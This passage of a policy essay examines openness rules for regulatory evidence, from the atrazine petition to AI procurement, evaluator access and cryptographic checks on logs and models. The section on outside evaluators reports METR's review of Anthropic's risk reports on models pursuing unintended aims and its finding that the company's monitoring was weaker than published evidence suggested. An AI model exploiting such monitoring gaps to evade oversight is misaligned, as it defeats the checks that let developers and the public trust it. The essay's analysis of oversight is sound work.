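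A second law, the Information Quality Act, followed in December 2000 as one section of a large spending law (Copeland and Simpson, *The Information Quality Act*, 2004). It is also called the Data Quality Act. Under the White House budget office's guidelines for it, people can ask an agency to correct information it has published. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes much industry use of the law, says that Jim Tozzi drafted it and that Congress passed it without debate.

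In November 2002 Tozzi, an adviser to a Washington group called the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, signed a petition about the weedkiller atrazine. Corn growers and a coalition of more than 1,000 farm groups and farmers joined it. The EPA was deciding whether farmers could keep using atrazine. Its risk assessment had described experiments by the biologist Tyrone Hayes in which very low concentrations gave male frogs ovarian tissue in their testes. The center's *Request for Correction of Information Contained in the Atrazine Environmental Risk Assessment* (2002) asked the EPA to say instead that there was "no reliable evidence" of such hormonal effects in the environment.

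The main argument didn't depend on finding a mistake in Hayes's work. It went roughly like this:

1. The Act's guidelines require information to be reliable, and influential information to be reproducible.
2. A committee of federal agencies, including the EPA, had said that a new test method must be validated before regulators use it.
3. The EPA admitted that it had not yet approved any test for hormonal effects in wildlife.
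4. So there was no reliable evidence of those effects.

The first three steps are reasonable, because a test may give different answers in different laboratories and regulators use validation to find out whether it does. The last step goes too far, because several laboratories could find the same harm before any committee approves a standard test for it. Official tests for a new kind of harm nearly always come after the first studies, so following this argument would exclude the earliest evidence of almost any new harm.

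The EPA later decided that its assessment did not suggest regulating atrazine on the basis of hormonal disruption "at this time". The Union of Concerned Scientists takes this as proof that the petition worked. The petition may have helped, but the EPA had written before it was filed that there was no conclusive evidence of harm to frogs' reproduction. The same center also filed a request about atrazine with the National Toxicology Program (2004). In 2019 it challenged a newer EPA assessment, but EPA (2019) declined to consider the challenge under its correction procedure. The science is still in dispute. In 2021 the EPA found that atrazine was harming more than 1,000 threatened and endangered species, but the Fish and Wildlife Service has since concluded that it threatens none of them with extinction. The Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against atrazine, has highlighted this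 contrast.

Other companies and trade groups used the Act in much the same way. Scientific American's *A Regulation on Regulations* recounts how the Salt Institute petitioned against a federal health institute that had publicised a study linking less salt to lower blood pressure. The paint maker Sherwin-Williams challenged state limits on fumes from its products by alleging flaws in a single spreadsheet. The EPA took nine months to deny that petition, and by then the company had gone to court with the same argument, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. Most of these accounts come from critics of the Act, who naturally chose bad cases. They are good evidence that companies used a law about information quality to fight regulation, but much weaker evidence that companies won, though even a denied petition can take up an agency's time.

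### Whose data stay closed

These laws did little to open companies' own research. The Shelby Amendment covers only federally funded research. The Information Quality Act covers information the government publishes, so it doesn't apply to a drug company's claims about its own product. Lisa Bero, the tobacco study's senior author, wanted laws that would make industry's research at least as accessible as the government's. She pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration relies on studies that drug makers supply and outsiders can rarely examine.

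The Secret Science Reform Act had a similar gap. House Science Committee Democrats, who opposed it, said that companies' trade-secret claims kept safety research on more than 17,000 chemicals out of public view, and that the bill did nothing about those claims. The bill barred the use of closed studies but didn't require their release, so a company might have kept its own evidence of harm out of a rule by keeping it secret.

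Even a rule that treats every study alike can favour companies. A manufacturer can publish data from its rat tests of a chemical whenever this helps its case, but a hospital that has followed patients for 15 years can't publish their records even if it wants to.

Defenders of openness rules reply, with good reason, that hiding data also keeps mistakes from being found. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that independent researchers normally settle scientific disputes by redoing the analysis, and that scientists should give them the data to do it. Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, calls it "hardly controversial" that the public should be able to assess an agency's science. A critic's selfish motive is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't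 make the claims false. The cement makers who disputed the EPA's kiln tests in the 1970s had money at stake, and the court still found that the agency owed them an answer.

*Science Advocacy and Scientific Due Process*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, described the Shelby Amendment as part of a trend in which all sides attack studies before the agency writes its rule. In the disputes over AI, many of those demanding prompts and outputs are environmental and good-government groups challenging a Republican administration. A chemical company could also use a disclosure rule that one of these groups would welcome today.

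### Three possible rules for AI

The misuse of openness rules against AI evidence is so far mostly a prediction. No court or agency appears to have rejected a sound AI analysis because outsiders couldn't rerun it. But a rule's effects depend a good deal on its wording, and three plausible wordings would help different people.

A rule that anyone must be able to rerun the analysis would exclude hosted models, retired models and analyses of confidential records. Suppose 1,000 comments raise an important objection, and a hosted model misses 50 of them while the best open-weight model the agency can run misses 100. The agency would have to use the open-weight model. It would also have to discard an analysis of prison files that exposed unfair treatment of inmates, because nobody could publish the files.

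Openness rules would benefit companies that release open-weight models and contractors who run them for agencies. They would also help anyone who wants to overturn a decision, because that person could wait until the vendor retired the model and then object that the analysis couldn't be rerun. Vendors of hosted models would lose, along with people who rely on regulations based on private records. The public would also benefit, since outsiders could test an open-weight model on new comments without permission.

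Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies influence regulation by using open model releases to seek exemptions from rules, and by using their own evaluations to present themselves as the technical authorities regulators should follow. They claim that the companies' stated reasons for open models and evaluations leave out this influence on regulation, not that either is useless. They also cite research comparing large technology companies' lobbying with the tobacco industry's.

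If a rule let agencies use any model whose vendor supplied the right documents, large developers would gain, because they have the staff to write those documents and already publish much of what they would contain. Smaller firms that build products on other companies' models would lose. According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), most federal contractors only integrate or use such models and can't compel the developers to disclose how they work. The coalition represents contractors of all sizes and wants lighter duties for them, but the problem it describes is real. The budget office similarly observes in its guidance that vendors closer to the original developer generally have more information to give.

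Agencies would also gain, since they could answer a commenter's questions by pointing to a folder of documents. This would hurt commenters, because a description of a model doesn't show how it labelled their letters. Outsiders also can't easily check the documents. Shen and colleagues find that it is extremely hard to verify a developer's description of its training data by examining the finished model. They warn of an "enforcement gap" between what a law requires and what is enforced, and they cite work arguing that disclosure can benefit large technology companies by giving an illusion of change.

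**Requiring openness only for new evidence** would favour existing policy, though it seems fair because nobody could have kept records for a rule that didn't exist. Suppose an agency cancelled a set of grants in 2025 using a vague AI prompt and saved no outputs, and in 2029 new officials want to restore some of them after a careful AI review. The review would need a full log and published tests, but the cancellations wouldn't. That would put the people trying to change the earlier decision at a disadvantage to the officials who made it and anyone who had benefited from it. The same requirement would protect an old safety rule against a hasty AI review that recommended repeal, so whether it does good depends on which policy came first.

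### The order on "woke AI"

Critics could describe one existing federal disclosure rule for AI vendors as a rule about content. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), the text of Executive Order 14319, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should be accurate and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

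The order lets developers build partisan judgements into a model's outputs if the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. At least in theory, a vendor could therefore sell a model with a political slant if it disclosed the slant.

The budget office's guidance came in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, separates what agencies must request from what they may request:

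| Every purchase of a language model | Only if the agency decides it needs more |
|---|---|
| Policy on acceptable uses | System prompts |
| Summary "cards" on the model, system or data | Methods and results of the vendor's bias tests |
| Guides for users | Content filters, and tests in which people try to make the model misbehave |
| A way to report bad outputs | Changes that a reseller made to the model |

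Vendors therefore don't have to reveal the system prompt in a routine purchase. Free open-source models are exempt from the requirements, although agencies should still check them. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* went further, with a contract clause requiring vendors to describe their system prompts and supply evaluation results whenever the government asks.

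Much of this serves buyers. A system prompt takes precedence over what the user types, and most providers keep theirs secret (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026). An agency that sorts comments with a hosted model has good reason to ask whether the vendor has told the model to avoid certain subjects. Vendors can also change a system prompt in minutes. *Who Controls the Conversation?*, the same paper, shows that in one week of July 2025, xAI removed a line from Grok's prompt that encouraged "politically incorrect" claims, put a similar line back, and then told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or the company. A copy of the prompt from the day of purchase would soon have been out of date. The Energy Department's clause requires advance notice of important changes to safety policies and content moderation, which would probably cover some edits of this kind.

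But the documents go to the agency, and the guidance doesn't require anyone to publish them. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) also objects that vendors test themselves and that the guidance sets no minimum level of detail. She gives the example of the documentation for Grok 4.1, which doesn't contain the word "bias".

The pressure on content comes from the consequences for vendors whom officials judge noncompliant. Under the order, a vendor must pay to remove its model if an agency cancels the contract for noncompliance, and the guidance makes meeting the requirements a condition of payment. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law firm's analysis, correctly notes that the guidance doesn't ban any particular model and only demands information. But the order names one ideology as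 a threat, so a vendor that wants to keep its contract can guess which answers will get it into trouble and might adjust its model without anyone in government asking.

The Energy Department's clause also drops the order's most useful idea, that openness can take the place of neutrality. It requires that a model's default answers not favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint, with no exception for a slant the vendor has disclosed. The vendor must therefore be both open and neutral, and the government decides whether it has met both requirements.

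The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, has moved the other way. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) explains that the March 2026 draft named DEI as an ideological dogma and let the government suspend a system until officials were satisfied. After industry objected, the GSA published a new version in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it no longer mentions DEI, protects trade secrets, and charges vendors for removal only if they fail to fix a problem after written notice. The government would also have to give a vendor enough information to understand its decision.

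The closest thing to a real case of misuse is a complaint that the administration isn't enforcing the order. Hickok's organisation and others told the budget office that Grok had produced conspiracy theories about South Africa and Holocaust deniers' talking points, and that federal use of it broke the neutrality requirement. In March 2026 Hickok wrote that the administration had taken no action and was expanding its use of Grok. Agencies also have to revise many existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", so a rule for new purchases can protect established vendors. None of this is evidence that an agency has used the order to punish a model for its views, or that a vendor has changed a model in response.

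Conservatives have also made a case for disclosure that avoids having officials judge content. *AI Transparency*, from the America First Policy Institute, argues that Congress should make the largest developers publish the values they build into their models and their test results, but should not "dictate where AI companies set the ideological dial". It cites Google's image generator, which in 2024 drew the American founders as Black women. People noticed because they knew what the founders looked like, but a similar choice about how a chatbot discusses taxes might go unseen. Published specifications would let customers choose another product and let courts compare a company's conduct with what it published. The institute's evidence that models lean left comes largely from political quizzes, which are weak evidence of whether a model sorts comments correctly. But its argument for disclosure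 doesn't depend on that evidence, and it applies just as well to an agency's own instructions, such as DOGE's question about DEI, which was also a hidden value judgement.

### Separating checking from exclusion

An openness requirement can make checking easier without giving anyone a means of discarding inconvenient evidence. Five features would help.

Everyone who submits an AI analysis to an agency should supply the same records. If the agency has to save its prompt and outputs, so should a trade association that submits its own AI summary of the comments. The requirements should be the same whether the evidence supports or opposes a rule, and regardless of who paid for the evidence.

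The budget office's guidelines under the Information Quality Act, the law behind the atrazine petition, offer a good model for weighing closed evidence instead of barring it. Where privacy or trade secrets keep data closed, agencies must apply "especially rigorous robustness checks" and document them, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Data Quality Act*. In the asthma example, the agency could publish the combined estimate with and without the confidential studies, and reduce their weight only if a check found a reason to. If a vendor had retired a model, the agency could rely on the model's saved outputs and a hand-labelled sample.

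Openness rules shouldn't apply retroactively. An old analysis shouldn't lose weight because it lacks a log that nobody was required to keep. But when an agency reopens a decision, it should ask the same questions about old and new evidence, and test both where it can. A deadline for existing vendors to comply isn't retroactive in this sense, because it changes only what they do from then on.

The EPA's 2021 rule let the Administrator decide which closed studies kept their full weight. An official who wants a particular result shouldn't also choose which evidence is exempt. The law could list the exceptions, give the decision to career staff or an outside panel, and require published reasons. The GSA's revised clause gives vendors similar protection through written notice and a chance to fix the problem. Scientists and commenters whose evidence an agency discounts would need the same protection.

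**Funding for access.** The Secret Science bill made the EPA, not the researchers, responsible for gathering the data behind each study, as the committee's Democrats complained. If Congress requires this without paying for it, the agency will drop the studies. Checking an AI system usually costs much less. Two people can each label 400 comments in about 13 hours. An agency could set aside money for this on every rule where AI sorted the comments, then let a group that opposes the rule draw the sample.

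## Can a system be checked without being published?

Anyone who doubts how an agency sorted public comments can mostly check the sorting against public documents. The prison forecasts are harder to check because the evidence is in inmates' files. A vendor's claim about a model is also harder to check if the vendor won't release the model's weights. In these cases somebody has to examine the evidence on the public's behalf, and governments, courts and companies already have four ways to arrange this.

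| Arrangement | Who holds the material | Who sees it | What they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediary | The original owner, who lends it under contract | Analysts the intermediary picks | All findings, but no individual records |
| Secure data room | A government body | Researchers it approves | Results that staff have cleared for privacy |
| Court or regulator | The agency or company, which must hand it over | Judges or officials, sometimes the other side's experts | A ruling or decision, without the secrets |
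| Outside evaluator | The company | The evaluator's staff | Whatever the contract allows |

### An intermediary that both sides accept

The Health Effects Institute's reanalysis of the air-pollution cohorts is the usual model. The owner lends the records under contract to an intermediary, which picks analysts whom neither side controls and publishes their findings.

A similar body could check the prison forecasts. The Bureau of Prisons would hand over the files, the forecasts and the later record of which inmates broke the rules. The body's analysts could then report how often the system was wrong and about whom.

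Checking through an intermediary only works if both sides trust the intermediary before they know the result, and few fields have such a body. It is also slow, so an agency may issue its rule long before the analysts finish. Access to the records ends after the check, so a reader who disagrees with one of the team's choices can't test a different one. Enstrom was in roughly this position when the institute turned down his proposals.

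### Secure data rooms

The US Census Bureau runs a network of about thirty secure rooms, the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, most of them at universities. Researchers use them to work on confidential records from the bureau and other statistical agencies, including health surveys. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. A researcher submits a proposal that names the datasets and methods. The agencies that own the data decide whether to approve it.
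2. The bureau checks the researcher's background and takes an oath of confidentiality, which lasts for life. Breaking it can mean five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.
3. The researcher writes and runs their own code at a terminal in the room. The records stay on the bureau's servers.
4. Staff review every result before it leaves. They might refuse a table in which one cell describes only three people, for example.
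5. The researcher publishes the cleared results.

Researchers bring their own code, so they can do a full reanalysis and not just repeat the owner's calculation. Other researchers can apply to use the same files and challenge a disputed finding, which they usually can't do when the finding comes from an intermediary.

Approval often takes months, longer than most comment periods. Projects that use the Census Bureau's own data must also benefit the bureau's programmes, and a project meant to prove another agency wrong may not qualify. Foreign researchers generally need to have lived in the United States for three of the previous five years.

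The review in step 4 is fairly harmless at the Census Bureau, which seldom cares how a study turns out. If the Bureau of Prisons ran a room for checking its own forecasts, its staff could hold back an embarrassing table by calling it a privacy risk, so another body would have to run the room. A sealed room also has no connection to a vendor's computers, so researchers there could study a hosted model's saved outputs but rerun only an open-weight model.

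### Courts and regulators

In a FOIA lawsuit, the agency normally gives the court a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record without revealing it. The judge can then read the records in private to check whether the descriptions are fair. In other lawsuits, a judge can issue a protective order that lets the other side's lawyers and expert witnesses see a company's secrets but bars them from telling their client. This is the standard way to let a rival's expert examine a trade secret. In the credit-check case, the EU court left that examination to a court or data protection authority instead.

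Regulators can inspect confidential material more often than courts can, and without waiting for a lawsuit. Drug makers give the US Food and Drug Administration individual patient records from their trials. The agency's statisticians rerun the analyses, and it publishes their reviews of the drugs it approves, with trade secrets removed. The EU's AI Act provides for authorities to demand the source code of a high-risk system, but only if they can't determine from tests and documents whether it complies.

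A court examines a system only when someone with a right to sue brings a case, and it considers only the question the case raises. Judge McMahon read a great many of ChatGPT's labels but never had to decide how accurate they were. A judge who reviews material alone also has no opposing party to point out what looks odd. Regulators are a better check on companies than on themselves. If the EPA uses a model to assess a chemical, the agency's right to see the model doesn't help anyone who distrusts the EPA.

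### Evaluators inside an AI company

Some AI developers now let outside evaluators see far more of their systems than they publish. For example, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models in August 2026 with some material removed. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, received the internal version.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's opinion of that section, which covers models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR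 to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is good evidence for controlled access. People who read only the public report would have thought the monitoring was better than it was, and METR could correct them without publishing the examples. It is also a warning about redacted reports, since on this point the withheld material made the company look worse. The omission may not have been self-serving, because details of weak monitoring could help someone evade it, but it still left readers with too favorable a picture.

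The same review shows the limits of checking a system without publishing it. Outsiders can't see the examples, so they can't judge whether METR read them correctly. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method, but readers normally won't hear about a veto that a company uses. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's report, so they had little chance of finding what its staff had missed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company disclosed a gap it had previously missed, which lasted eleven months, in the classifiers meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse.

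In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The effects showed in November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

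The terms had also changed. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers when it had done so and whether a finding depended on what was missing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR knew much more than it had in October, but readers had to take more of it on trust.

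Ajeya Cotra, who works on these investigations at METR, accepts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside scientists have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. She points out that nobody can tell a good evaluator from a lenient one without seeing the evidence. She also admits that METR's report on an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, explained its methods but left out its prompts. Evidently the checkers use language models too, and a sceptic could ask METR for the same things that commenters ask of agencies.

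Having the evaluator judge the redactions is a partial remedy. In an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. An agency could let an auditor do the same for a log with names and trade secrets blacked out.

Holding other people's secrets also makes an evaluator a target. METR (2026) describes two incidents at METR that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, they tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

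### Testing on secret terms

The US government has so far given the public much less information about its pre-release testing of AI models than METR has about its own. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In August the White House announced that the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

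Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text under FOIA and sued (Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government released 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received a copy, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text, the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the framework's "trusted partners", and the legal authority for all of these arrangements. The White House cyber office responded by withholding all 60 pages and, according to Bot Mutiny, said that it couldn't separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports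 that the office did this despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

Some of this secrecy is probably justified. The tests may include ways to break into computer networks, and a published list would help attackers and let developers train on the answers. But naming the legal authority seems unlikely to help an attacker.

Readers of METR's review know who did it, what the reviewers saw and what the company could cut, so they can discount it accordingly. The federal framework gives the public none of this information. If an official says a model has been through government testing, outsiders cannot tell what the model had to do or whether the government could have stopped its release. Confidential testing can deserve trust if its terms are public, but otherwise the public has little to rely on except its opinion of the officials.

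### Fingerprints for prompts and logs

With a cryptographic hash, an agency can keep its prompts secret today and still make it possible to prove later that it hasn't altered them. A standard program reads a file of any length and calculates a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. With the common method SHA-256, "hello" gives 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives a string beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint, or to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

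Suppose an agency uses a model to sort public comments on a proposed rule. It saves its full log of the work in one file, calculates the file's fingerprint and prints the fingerprint in the Federal Register with the final rule. If a court orders the agency to release the file two years later, anyone can run the same fingerprint program on the released copy. If the fingerprints match, the agency hasn't changed the file since it published the rule. An auditor in a secure room could make the same comparison before starting work.

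Fingerprints have two small practical problems. Saving the file in another format can change its fingerprint. Someone could also confirm a guess at a short prompt, such as DOGE's question about DEI, by calculating fingerprints for likely wordings until one matched. The usual fix for this second problem is to add a long random string to the file before calculating the fingerprint.

A more serious problem is that a fingerprint can't show that a file is complete or truthful. An agency that tried thirty prompts could fingerprint only the run it liked. It would do better to fingerprint every run as it happens and include the previous fingerprint in each new file, so that removing a run from the middle would break the chain. Even then, staff could use a personal account for runs they wanted to hide.

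Still, outsiders can learn from a published fingerprint that a log exists. In the humanities grants case, the government's first record left out ChatGPT. If the law had required a published fingerprint for each AI run, the plaintiffs would have known what to ask for or, if the fingerprint was missing, would have had a clear violation to complain about.

### Proving which model answered

A saved log may include a model's name, but if the model is hosted, the agency has to trust the vendor that this model produced the answers. A vendor could route some requests to a cheaper model to save money. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared the answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models with answers from the weights that Meta had released. They detected differences in 11 of the 31. Compressing a model to run faster also changes its answers,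 so a difference doesn't prove that a service cheated. The test also needs a reference copy of the model, which outsiders don't have if the model is secret.

Cryptography can show which model produced an answer without giving the checker a copy of the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that uses a type of proof called a zkSNARK. The provider first commits to a model, much as an agency would commit to a log by publishing its fingerprint. With each answer, the provider then supplies a short mathematical proof that the committed model produced that answer. The user can check the proof without seeing the weights.

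Progress has been quick. *zkGPT* (Qu et al., 2025) proved a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. FlashProve is a prototype for mixture-of-experts models, a design common among large models. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. The British tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses for £240. If the same overhead applied, proving every label would cost roughly £17,000 to £23,000.

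An agency wouldn't need proof of every label. The vendor could commit to all its answers, and an auditor could then pick 400 at random for proof, which would cost under £200 at the same rates. If the vendor had used a different model for even 1 percent of the answers, the auditor would have about a 98 percent chance of catching at least one. The vendor would have to save enough detail about each run to prove it afterwards.

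A cheaper method uses a special chip that signs a statement about the software it is running. *TEE.fail* (2025) showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 can extract the secret keys from such chips and forge the statements. The attack needs physical access to the machine, but the vendor, who is the party under suspicion, has that access.

A proof of this kind shows only that the committed model gave the answer. The answer can still be wrong, and the agency can still miscount the labels. Such a proof would be most useful if the vendor's test results carried the same commitment, since an agency could then confirm that the model it was paying for was the one someone had tested.

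### Who picks the checker?

Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Its critics want more independence than that. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to the company, too small, and has no authority at Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit.

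METR's published verdicts suggest that it doesn't simply please its hosts. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote of Anthropic's February report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic later gave METR more access. But the complaint about authority stands, because a good record under one set of managers doesn't bind the next. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on terms that let any of them withdraw partway through. An evaluator in that position has to consider whether a harsh finding will affect its chances of being invited back.

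A consulting firm that hopes for more work from the company it is checking has a reason to be lenient, even if it owns no shares in that company. Having someone else choose the evaluator would help. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, may ask for an outside review of the risk report but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Splitting the funding also helps. The Health Effects Institute gets half its core money from the regulator and half from the industry, so neither can cut off all of it alone.

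Critics usually have the most trouble getting access, because in all four arrangements somebody can refuse them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours for third-party evaluators, meaning legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. This would help those who test a public chatbot without an invitation, but it wouldn't give anyone access to an agency's files.

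The United States already has a checker that agencies don't choose, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). It works for Congress, has a legal right to agency records and publishes most of its reports. Inspectors general have similar access within their own departments, but the president can dismiss them, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. The GAO could examine the system behind the prison forecasts and let groups that represent inmates name one of the analysts, who would work under the same confidentiality rules and penalties as the rest of the team.
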